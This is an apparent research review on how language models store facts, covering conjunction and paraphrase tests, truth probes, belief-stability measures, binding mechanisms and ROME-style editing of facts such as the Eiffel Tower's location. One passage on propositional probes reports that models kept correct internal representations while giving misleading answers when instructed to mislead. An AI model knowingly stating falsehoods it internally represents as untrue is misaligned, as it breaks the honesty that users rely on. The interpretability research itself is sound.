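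Recent work splits long statements into sub-claims and checks each one. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence for or against them. One claim is that the gene variant APOE4 increases two harmful processes in neurons and delays the degeneration of certain cells. Another version is identical except that "causing" replaces "delaying", which makes it false. The system judged both versions to be supported when it checked each as a whole. When it split the false version into three sub-claims, it correctly rejected the one about causing degeneration.

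*CREDENCE* reports that checking whole claims failed mainly because several true parts hid a false one. GPT-4.1 made similar errors in Cao and colleagues' version of Anderson's experiment, often accepting new combinations of names that it had seen separately. In both cases the system seems to have judged a claim by how much of it matched what it had read. A model that judges conjunctions this way would often accept a conjunction while rejecting one of its parts, whether it stores beliefs as sentences or as records.

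Splitting a statement also requires a way to recombine the results. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating how confident an AI agent should be in its work, treats a claim as equivalent to the conjunction of its sub-claims. For example, "the bug is fixed" might become "the reported fault no longer occurs" and "the change introduced no new faults". The method requires the sub-claims to be independent, given the task and what the agent has done. This may be reasonable for a well-chosen pair of checks on a computer program. It is riskier for a biography, because a model that has mixed up two people is likely to get many details wrong at once. Multiplying its confidence in twenty such details, at 0.95 each, could give 0.36 when the right figure was much higher.

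### Rewording the relation and renaming the entity

ParaRel, a test that Yanai Elazar and others published in 2021, measured how often a model gave the same answer to different wordings of a fact. Hase and colleagues used the same measure and found that their small models gave consistent answers less than 70 percent of the time. One of their paraphrases turned "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" into "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Only the relation differs between the two questions, so a model that changes its answer has probably failed to treat the two relations as equivalent.

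Another of their datasets changed both the name and the wording of the relation. It paired a prompt about which award "Mary Good" had received with one about what "Mary Lowe Good" was a winner of. A model that answered only the first correctly might not have recognised the longer name, or might not have connected winning with receiving an award. Averages over such pairs don't show whether a model keeps records, because they mix the more informative change with the less informative one.

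A better test would collect ten facts that a model knows about a person under one name, then ask for all ten under another name. If the model averaged half right across people and each fact carried over independently, it would usually get four to six right for each person, and nearly all or nearly none right only about 2 percent of the time. If the model stores records, those scores should be common. Separate sentences could also produce them if the model converted both names into a single symbol before looking anything up, but sentences that share one symbol for the person are effectively a record.

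Some evidence suggests that models group different names for the same entity together. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied two problems that any system of records has to solve: different entities can share a name, and one entity can have several names. They grouped the vectors that five models produced for names in text and checked whether the groups matched the real entities. One score measured how well the groups separated different entities, and another measured how well they kept mentions of the same entity together. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Information about which entity a name referred to took up only a small part of the vector space, in early layers.

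This fits the idea that a model first works out who a text is about and then uses the result to retrieve facts, but it doesn't show that retrieving the facts depends on that result. Mentions of Curie also tend to occur in texts about similar subjects, which could make their vectors alike even if the model had no record of her. The lower scores are consistent with many mistakes, so a model may well treat some pairs of names as one person and fail to connect others.

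Replacing a name with a description is a harder test. *GRACE* (2025) compared how well models and human quiz players judged their own chances of being right. Models did best on questions with specific names closely connected to the answer, and struggled when a question described something instead of giving its title. If a model stored its facts about Marie Curie in a record under her name, that would explain why "the woman who discovered polonium" works less well than her name for retrieving her birthplace. But a model with no records could have the same difficulty because of the reversal curse, since it would have to get from polonium to Curie before it could use any fact about her.

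The benchmark by Hasan and colleagues uses invented people, so it gives a baseline for how much changing a name affects answers when the model has nothing stored about either person. They compared names from seven nationality groups with the letters X and Y. For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy for every group was within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy for the letters. Changing the form of the question mattered far more. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, was right every time when asked whether it was valid or invalid to draw a conclusion, but only half the time when asked whether the conclusion did or did not follow. Most of this gap came from the wording "Does it not follow that", which people can also find ambiguous. Failures after rewording are therefore common even when the model has nothing to retrieve.

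*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of close variants, separates failures that recur across versions of a task from those that affect only one. It contains 136 families of four elementary questions. The questions in a family require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt, but their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each was only 80 to 92 percent.

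If a model lacked the ability that a family tested, it should have failed several of the family's four questions. Kelly and colleagues found little sign of this. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a given question correctly on all four attempts with probability 0.938. If its failures on different questions were unrelated, it would pass all four questions in a family 77.4 percent of the time (0.938⁴), and it actually did so 80.5 percent of the time. Across the twelve best models, the correlation between failures within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, and in most families where a model failed any question, it failed just one.

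The exam isn't evidence about how models store facts, because it tests tasks such as counting objects and reading charts, and more than half of its questions include images. But its results are useful to anyone who tests memory with paraphrases. About half of the shortfall across whole families came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A model that answers two wordings differently might therefore have given different answers to one wording asked twice, and researchers should repeat each question to find out. Different models also often failed the same variant, including 15 of the 18 models in one family, so the failures were not all random. When a model fails after a change of name, researchers can check whether other models fail there too, since the new question may simply be harder.

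### Conjunctions about one entity or two

If facts about an entity share a record, a model should tend to get them right or wrong together. Its performance on conjunctions about one person should then differ from its performance on conjunctions about two people, even if it is equally accurate on the separate facts.

Hasan and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They tested whether models would reject the invalid inference from "two things are each probable" to "both will probably happen". Some premises described two people at one event, and others described one person doing two things.

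| Model | Correct rejections, two people | Correct rejections, one person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% |
| Average of all 29 models | 52% | 39% |

Some models were much more willing to combine claims when the claims were about one person. The wording offers a simpler explanation for this than models pooling what they know about each person. In the example that Hasan and colleagues give, the person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. Someone who presents at an event normally attends it, so if the presentation is 60 percent likely, doing both is also about 60 percent likely. The models that accepted the inference may have sensibly assumed this. The facts were also in the prompt, as in most of the tests described so far.

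The following design, which is this report's own proposal, would test facts that a model learned in training. Researchers would choose pairs of entities, take two facts about each, and arrange the same four facts in two ways. With Curie and Einstein, the conjunctions about one entity would be:

- Curie was born in Warsaw and Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
- Einstein was born in Ulm and Einstein won one Nobel Prize.

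The conjunctions about two entities would be:

- Curie was born in Warsaw and Einstein won one Nobel Prize.
- Einstein was born in Ulm and Curie won two Nobel Prizes.

Every fact occurs once in each set, so the separate facts are equally hard in both. The entities would have to be less famous, because strong models rarely get such facts about Curie or Einstein wrong. Researchers would first ask about each fact separately, several times and in several wordings, to measure how well the model knew it. They would then ask for immediate yes-or-no answers about the conjunctions, mixed with versions with one false part so that a habit of answering "yes" would not help. Finally, they would check whether errors clustered by entity, using the kind of calculation Kelly and colleagues applied to their families of questions.

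Such clustering would mean little unless the researchers controlled for fame. Suppose that a model stores every fact separately. Half of the entities in the test are famous, and the model knows each fact about them with a probability of 0.9. The other half are obscure, and the probability is 0.3. The model then knows both parts of a conjunction about one entity 45 percent of the time, the average of 0.81 and 0.09. If the researchers instead pair facts about two entities at random, the average probability for each fact is 0.6, so the model knows both 36 percent of the time. The nine-point gap arises only because some entities occur in far more training text than others, so it is not evidence for records.

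Pairing entities of equal fame removes this effect. Suppose instead that all the entities are equally famous and the model has a usable record for 75 percent of them. Each entry in a usable record is correct 80 percent of the time, so the model again knows 60 percent of the facts overall. The chance that it knows two facts about the same entity is 48 percent (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8), while the chance that it knows one fact about each of two entities is still 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6).

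| How the model stores facts | One entity | Two entities paired at random | Two entities of equal fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with half the entities famous | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| In records, with all entities equally famous | 48% | 36% | 36% |

Matching people for fame would need care, because a simple measure such as page views may not reflect how much a model has read about someone. A model can also associate two facts because the same passages mention both, so researchers should prefer facts that rarely appear together. And a conjunction about one person might be easier to process, however the facts are stored, because the model can use the fact that both parts of the sentence are about the same person. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating the test with invented people whose facts are in the prompt. The results would be evidence about storage only if the advantage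 for conjunctions about one person were larger with facts from training than with facts from the prompt.

The same questions could also provide evidence for sentence storage. Suppose models often accept common conjunctions, such as "Curie discovered polonium and radium", but get one of the parts wrong when asked about it separately. If they rarely do this with unusual combinations of equally well-known facts, they probably store the common conjunctions as separate items. A stricter test would teach a model an invented conjunction and then ask about each part.

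Even if failures still clustered after all these controls, that would not settle how the weights store the facts. Separate entries that rely on one vector for the name, as in the key-value design by Nichani and colleagues, would also fail together.

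## What probes read from a model's activations

An inconsistent answer can come from how a model retrieves facts, combines them or puts them into words. Probes let researchers examine an earlier stage of the model's processing. A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true from the vector the model computes for it. If the probe works on statements outside its training data, the model's activations contain some signal of truth, and researchers can test how negating a claim or joining it to another affects that signal.

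### Training a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied three sizes of Meta's open model Llama-2. They compiled lists of simple statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which they labelled true, and "The city of Baghdad is in China", which is false. Other lists covered Spanish vocabulary and comparisons between numbers.

They first used activation patching to find where the model might represent the truth of a whole statement. They gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, asked whether it was true, and replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a prompt about Toronto. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of vectors moved the answer towards "true": those at the city's name, those at the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They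 took the vectors for their probes from the second group.

Their simplest probe needs only two averages. If μ⁺ is the average vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For a new statement, the probe subtracts the average vector of all the statements from the statement's own vector to get *x*. The probe's probability that the statement is true is σ(θ · *x*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). For a statement at (2.5, 4), subtracting the overall average of (2, 1) gives *x* = (0.5, 3), so θ · *x* is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The second number doesn't affect the probability because its average is the same for true and false statements.

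A probe could learn a distinction that the model doesn't make. To check, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B and a copy with random weights. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four probes scored 1 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one. The signal therefore comes from what the model learned in training.

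### Testing whether the model uses the signal

If a model uses the truth direction, adding θ to its vectors for a false statement should make it treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark tried this on statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", after prompts that asked for a verdict. Let *D* be the average difference between the model's probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE", and *D*\* the same difference after the change. The size of the effect on false statements is

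(*D*\* − *D*_false) / (*D*_true − *D*_false)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones. Subtracting θ from the vectors for true statements tested the opposite change.

| Probe and its training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
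| Difference of averages, city statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, the same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference of averages did, but changing the smaller model's vectors along its direction had much less effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

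The probes in the last row learned to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of texts, with no information about truth, and still had large effects. Among the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model gave the text, so the interventions may have partly changed how expected a statement seemed. The model also responded only with a label. If the vector represented a belief, changing it should affect other uses of the claim too.

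### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

Accuracy requires the beliefs researchers decode to be mostly right on questions where a model ought to know the answer, since otherwise they couldn't help explain the model's success. Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another and to stay the same when the statements are reworded. It also requires the method to work on logical combinations, so if it can decode "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to decode their conjunction.

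Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. A model could track truth differently in every domain, but then nobody could use a probe to find out what it believed about a new one. The fourth condition, use, is that the model uses the representation to produce its text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the representation as a belief.

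A model could meet all four conditions with either storage format. Coherence is the most relevant to the dispute because it covers conjunctions. But a model that stored "A and B" separately could be coherent if its stored items happened to agree, and a model that worked out every conjunction from its parts could be coherent too.

### Negated statements

Herrmann and Levinstein arrived at these conditions after earlier probes had failed. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, they re-examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the statements contained "not", even after some training on other negated sentences.

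A second method, by Collin Burns and others, used no labels. It searched for a direction that classified a claim and its negation oppositely, but it also failed when the negations were worded differently. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties besides truth separate claims from their negations in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in some other possible world.

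The first probes may have picked up how closely two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. Marks and Tegmark found signs of such a feature in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction and their negations in the opposite one. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally lined up. The model seems to first compute whether the city and country match and only afterwards account for "not".

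Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave a geometric explanation in 2024. Models represent truth along more than one direction, and the direction that best separates true affirmative statements from false ones differs from the one that works for statements in general. As a simplified example, suppose a model has a general feature, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a second feature that equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two together, and the sum is 0 for every negated statement, whether true or false.

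| Statement | General feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is perfectly accurate on affirmative statements but no better than chance on negated ones. Training it on both kinds would stop it from relying on the second feature.

More capable models seem to need less of this help. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. Here, "carried over" means only that the score exceeded 0.5.

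### Conjunctions and disjunctions

To test conjunctions, Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city statements into 1,500 sentences of the form "It is the case both that … and that …". They also made 1,500 disjunctions, which use "either" and "or" and are true if at least one part is true. So that half of the sentences of each type would be true, they made each part true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) in conjunctions and 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29) in disjunctions.

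In the two larger models, true and false statements in these lists separated clearly, as single statements did, but the separation appeared in later layers for conjunctions. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that, for a conjunction "A and B", a model may evaluate A, then B, and then combine the results. If it had retrieved a stored result for the whole sentence, there would be no obvious reason for the delay.

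*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on single statements that Bürger and colleagues had assembled on the same six topics, then tested the probes on conjunctions and disjunctions of those statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe scored above 0.5 on every topic. On animals, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, they did noticeably better with conjunctions than with disjunctions.

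A score above 0.5 is weak evidence that a model represents the truth of a whole conjunction. Suppose the conjunctions are balanced as Marks and Tegmark's were, and a probe detects only whether the second part is true. It will correctly classify every true conjunction and the 59 percent of false conjunctions whose second part is false, but not the rest, where only the first part is false. Counting ties as half, it scores 0.79 without combining the two parts. Stronger evidence would therefore have to come from scores well above 0.79, or from separate results for false conjunctions according to which part is false.

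Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to linear probes trained on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' output, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Training probes on varied data produced directions that held across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for the attention heads, so a probe on the residual stream may mix a fairly clean signal with others.

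### Graded belief stability

In the most extensive test of coherence so far, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied whether a belief survives alongside a model's other beliefs. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so that the probe could learn to classify statements as "neither" as well as "true" or "false".

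If the probe's most probable verdict on a statement was "true", they counted the statement as one of the model's beliefs. They then took each belief *P* with each other claim *x* that the model did not reject, and applied a second probe to the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is

γ(*P*) = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x* tested)

where *t* is the lowest probability of "true" that any of the model's beliefs received. If a belief stays above *t* alongside 880 of 1,000 other claims, its stability is 0.88.

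The first probe's verdicts on *P* and *x* limit what the second can consistently give. In the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "Given *x*, *P*" has the same truth value as *P* unless *x* is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. Every case in which the conditional is true is then a case in which *P* is true, and the same goes for falsity. Writing T, F and N for the probabilities of the three verdicts, this gives

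T(*P* given *x*) ≤ T(*P*)

F(*P* given *x*) ≤ F(*P*)

F(*x*) ≤ N(*P* given *x*) ≤ N(*P*) + F(*x*)

At most 0.21 percent of the pairs satisfied all these limits in any combination of model and subject. This figure makes the probabilities look less coherent than they are, because even a small discrepancy fails a pair. For example, a pair fails if a model's probability that Oslo is not in Norway rises from 0.01 to 0.03 after "Given that Surat is in India". Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how far each set of nine probabilities was from the nearest coherent set, as the root-mean-square change per probability.

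| | City locations | Uses of medicines | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Typical stability of a belief | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more when challenged | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The first two rows give medians across models. The distances are modest, but averaging over nine probabilities can hide a larger conflict. If one probability were 0.19 too high and the other eight were exactly right, the distance would be about 0.06. On medicines, the smallest Llama model's probability for "neither" exceeded the upper limit in 88 percent of pairs, by an average of 0.28. The models' beliefs about cities seem nearly coherent, but their beliefs about medicines and words seem less so.

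For the last row, the researchers paired beliefs with nearly equal probability but different stability, and challenged the model three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs usually shifted more, but the effects were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So stability provides some information about behaviour that a single probability doesn't, but not much about any one model.

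These results are only indirect evidence about how models store beliefs. Most of the pairs joined claims about different cities, medicines or words, so they don't show whether facts about one entity depend on a shared record. A more relevant test would be whether accepting a claim about Curie changes a model's other beliefs about Curie more than its beliefs about Einstein.

Dies and colleagues also tried conjunctions, training one probe for "*x* and *P*" and another for "*P* and *x*". The two probes led to different estimates. The vector at the end of a sentence depends on word order however the model stores the facts, so this difference doesn't show that the model stores the two orders as separate sentences, even though an entity record would not need to distinguish them. The researchers also caution against inferring that the model's beliefs depend on order.

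### A verdict is not a stored sentence

Even if a probe detected truth perfectly at the full stop of "Curie was born in Warsaw and Curie won two Nobel Prizes", this would not show that the model had stored that sentence as true. By the full stop the model has processed every word, and it may have just worked out that the sentence is true from facts it stores in some other form.

Several results suggest that models form such verdicts on the spot. The lists that Marks and Tegmark used included 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". A model can compare the numbers, so it does not need to store each statement. Yet in the two larger models, probes trained only on numerical comparisons classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95 percent accuracy. The same signal evidently covers both claims a model can calculate and claims it has to remember.

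*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on general facts also worked on questions about passages in the prompt, and on judging whether a summary was faithful to a news article. If the model hasn't seen the article before, it can't have stored whether the summary is faithful. The same reasoning applies to the random conjunctions. Hardly any text states that Sevastopol is in Ukraine and Baghdad is in China, so a model that marks this sentence as false must be using something other than a record of the sentence.

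A model's judgement of an answer as it writes can also conflict with the facts it has stored. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied when models retract wrong answers they have just given. Models retracted an answer only when a probe indicated that they "believed" it was wrong as they wrote it, and this belief often conflicted with their answers to direct factual questions. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made the models more likely to check their answer and retract it. For example, a model might name Einstein when asked for a physicist born in Warsaw and not retract the answer, although it would answer "Ulm" if asked where Einstein was born. A truth probe could detect the model's judgement of its answer but miss the stored birthplace.

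It would help to know whether models represent truths they compute in the same way as truths they retrieve. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) located a truth axis in 14 models without training a probe, by finding the main direction in which the activations for pairs of nearly identical true and false statements differ. The paper ends with a preregistered prediction about whether its findings extend to statements whose truth a model computes instead of retrieving.

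Researchers could adapt truth probes to test storage by changing a model's activations partway through a conjunction. They would push the vector at the end of the first clause, "Curie was born in Warsaw", towards falsity, then measure the truth signal at the end of the whole sentence. If the model computes the conjunction's truth from its parts, the final signal should fall. If it recognises a familiar conjunction as a unit, the signal might persist, and should do so more often for common conjunctions than for unusual ones. Researchers could also read the model's vectors before the claim appears, as the probes in the biography experiments did at a person's name.

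### Reading who has which property

A truth probe classifies a sentence as true or false but doesn't show which facts the model is using. In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt developed propositional probes, which decode simple facts from a model's activations as it processes a prompt.

Suppose a prompt says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. Detecting the two names and two occupations doesn't show who has which job, since the same four items would be present if Greg were the physicist. The model must also link each person to the right occupation, which is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found evidence that models mark an entity and its properties with matching vectors. When they swapped these vectors between two people, the model's answers about them swapped too.

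A propositional probe first applies ordinary probes to each token to recognise names and properties. It then compares the vector for each property with the vector for each name within the binding subspace, a small part of the vector space where things that belong together have similar vectors. If the text says Greg is a nurse, "nurse" should be close to "Greg" there and far from "Laura". Finally, the probe pairs each property with the closest name and outputs facts such as "Greg works as a nurse".

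The researchers tested this with a fixed list of relations and possible properties. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The decoded facts also matched the prompt in several situations where the model's answers did not, such as when the prompt included an instruction to mislead. A model can therefore represent who does what correctly and still give a different answer. Whether that representation counts as a belief depends on how much of the model's other behaviour it guides.

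Binding of this kind supports a version of the entity record that has no container. If everything the prompt states about Greg carries his label, the model can collect his properties by searching for that label, even though they remain at different tokens. Goodman and Gray's "mental filing without mental files" describes this arrangement well. A defender of inner sentences could describe it equally well as a set of short sentences that share one symbol for Greg.

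### Looking back through a story

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash et al. (2026) worked out how a model uses such links to answer questions. They studied short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, possibly without seeing what the other does. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then asked the model what Bob thinks is in the bottle.

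While reading the story, the model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, a vector that marks whether it came first or second among its kind. By the time the model has processed "beer", the vector at that word also contains the IDs of Bob and the bottle:

(first character, first object) → first state: "beer"

(second character, second object) → second state: "coffee"

The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model retrieves the IDs for the first character and the first object. Attention finds an earlier position with the same pair, at "beer", and copies back the ID "first state". Prakash et al. call this step the binding lookback. In the second step, the answer lookback, attention uses that ID to return to the same position and fetch the word "beer" itself.

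A third lookback deals with what the characters can see. If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model creates a visibility ID that links the two. It uses this ID to retrieve information about Bob and update its representation of Carla's beliefs. The model attributes all these beliefs to characters, so in the terms used here, its own active belief is that Bob thinks the bottle contains beer.

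This mechanism looks more like a list of separate facts than a record under Bob's name. The model finds each state through a character and an object together, much as the key-value design by Nichani and colleagues finds each answer through a subject and a relation. The vector at Bob's first mention can't hold a record that includes the beer, because that vector is finished before "beer" appears. If Bob's name comes up again later, the model could gather his properties there, but this isn't necessary because it can look back to where they appear in the story.

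### One slot for belief and reality

When a character in a story thinks a red ball is blue, the model has to keep the believed colour separate from the real one. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* found that three models represent both colours in the same part of the vector space, the value slot. A separate part, the router, selects which colour a question about the story refers to.

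The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers located the part of the vector space that carried the answer to questions about a character's belief, and used it to replace the model's representation of the answer to a question about reality. They also did the reverse. These swaps moved the model's answer nearly all the way to the new value, though they should have had little effect if the model represented the two kinds of value differently.

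| Effect of a swap across the two kinds of question | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Swapping the router | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An effect of 1 is a complete change, and the value slot's baseline was 0.03. The router showed the opposite pattern, with effects well below the study's limit of 0.30. The value slot and the router were both in the middle half of the models' layers.

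The finding gives some substance to the belief-box metaphor, which separates what someone represents from the attitude they take to it. In these models, the colour seems to be represented without any mark of whether it is real or only believed, and the router supplies that information when a question requires it. A probe that reads only the value slot therefore couldn't show whether the model treats "blue" as true. Although the two colours share a slot, the model may hold both at once elsewhere in the story and bring one into the slot to answer.

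### From temporary records to stored beliefs

Propositional probes, lookbacks and the value slot all concern facts in a model's prompt. They show that models can represent who has which property without storing whole sentences, and that researchers can change one part of such a representation and predict how the model will answer. Some of these temporary representations combine features of sentences and entity records, keeping facts separate but linking them with a shared label.

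The weights may be arranged quite differently from the activations. Before it reads the story, a model has nothing stored about Bob's bottle. Its weights give it a general ability to label characters and objects and find them again, which would work for any other names. Curie's birthplace, however, has to be stored in the weights, because a prompt that mentions only her name contains no earlier "Warsaw" for the model to attend to. The model could retrieve this information from separate items or from a single record, and in either case attach the same label to everything it retrieved.

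Someone who remembers facts about Curie as separate sentences could likewise write them all on one card before giving a talk. The card would show how they organised the talk but not how they had remembered the facts. An experiment on binding could still help to connect how a model organises facts from a prompt with how it stores facts in its weights. Researchers could give the model a text that mentions Curie and Einstein without saying where either was born, then swap the labels that bind each person to their properties. If the model then gives Einstein's birthplace, Ulm, as Curie's, it retrieves stored facts through the same labels that it uses for facts in the prompt. If it swaps the facts stated in the text but still gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, it uses her name to retrieve stored facts by a separate route.

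## What else changes when one fact is changed

Probes read the information that is active while a model processes a text. Researchers can study stored beliefs more directly through model editing, in which they change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. They can then ask the model about other facts.

Editing one fact should have different effects under the two formats. Suppose an edit changes a model's belief about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. If the model stores beliefs as separate sentences, a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and is made of iron" could survive the edit. If it stores a record for the tower, every answer that draws on the tower's location should change, while its height and designer stay the same.

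Under either format, changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome need not change everything that follows logically from it. The question "Which famous tower is in Rome?" starts from Rome, and the model's record for Rome may not include the tower. The distance from the tower to the Louvre also depends on where the Louvre is, and the model has to calculate it. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence against a shared record only if the answer depends on the changed entry alone. A model that stores separate sentences might infer many consequences from the new sentence, so a changed answer is evidence against separate sentences only if the model didn't infer it.

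### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

After causal tracing suggested that the middle MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues tested this by writing new facts into one of those layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second half of the layer as a matrix *W* that maps keys to values.

To move the tower, ROME first finds its key, *k*. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "The Eiffel Tower", and averages the layer's inner activations at the last token of the name. Next it searches for a value, *v*, that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces *W* with

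*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* describes how keys typically overlap, estimated from Wikipedia text. In the simplest case, where *C* has no effect and all keys have length 1, any key *q* now produces

*Ŵq* = *Wq* + (*k* · *q*)(*v* − *Wk*)

After the edit, the tower's own key produces the new value *v*. A key at right angles to it still produces its old value, and the value for a key with a similarity of 0.1 changes a tenth as much as the tower's.

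The key contains the tower's name but not the relation "is in", so the new value replaces everything this layer used to add at the tower's name. Only the penalty in the search protects the tower's other properties.

Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL in 7,500 tests. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one essentially every time for the original wording, and 96.4 percent of the time for rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. In a demonstration with GPT-J, an edit also changed answers to related questions. The edited model answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome when asked how to get there from Berlin, and named places in Rome when asked what was nearby.

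The edit did not work in reverse. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests mostly on GPT-2. After the edit, the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and still gave "Eiffel Tower" for the famous tower in Paris. In one case it then added "It's in Rome", apparently using the old link from Paris to the tower and the new link from the tower to Rome. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that each direction needs its own edit. Like the reversal curse, this result is compatible with both formats.

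Edits also often failed to carry over when a prompt described the entity instead of naming it. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French, the model answered French whenever his name appeared, and once added that he was born in Paris. When the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon", it answered Spanish. The model may have failed to reach a shared record, but the same result could occur if it identifies the founder as Bezos only after the edited layer, because his key would then never pass through that layer.

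*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared the interpretable features, or recurring patterns of activation, that a model used before and after it was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, while features for French history disappeared. The edit evidently did more than make the word "Rome" more likely. But the new features might come from the model's associations with Rome, which any mention of the city could activate, rather than from a record of the tower.

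### Ripple effects

In 2023, two sets of tests measured how far edits spread. Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a set of questions about facts close to the edited one, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average accuracy in GPT-2 XL on four kinds of question.

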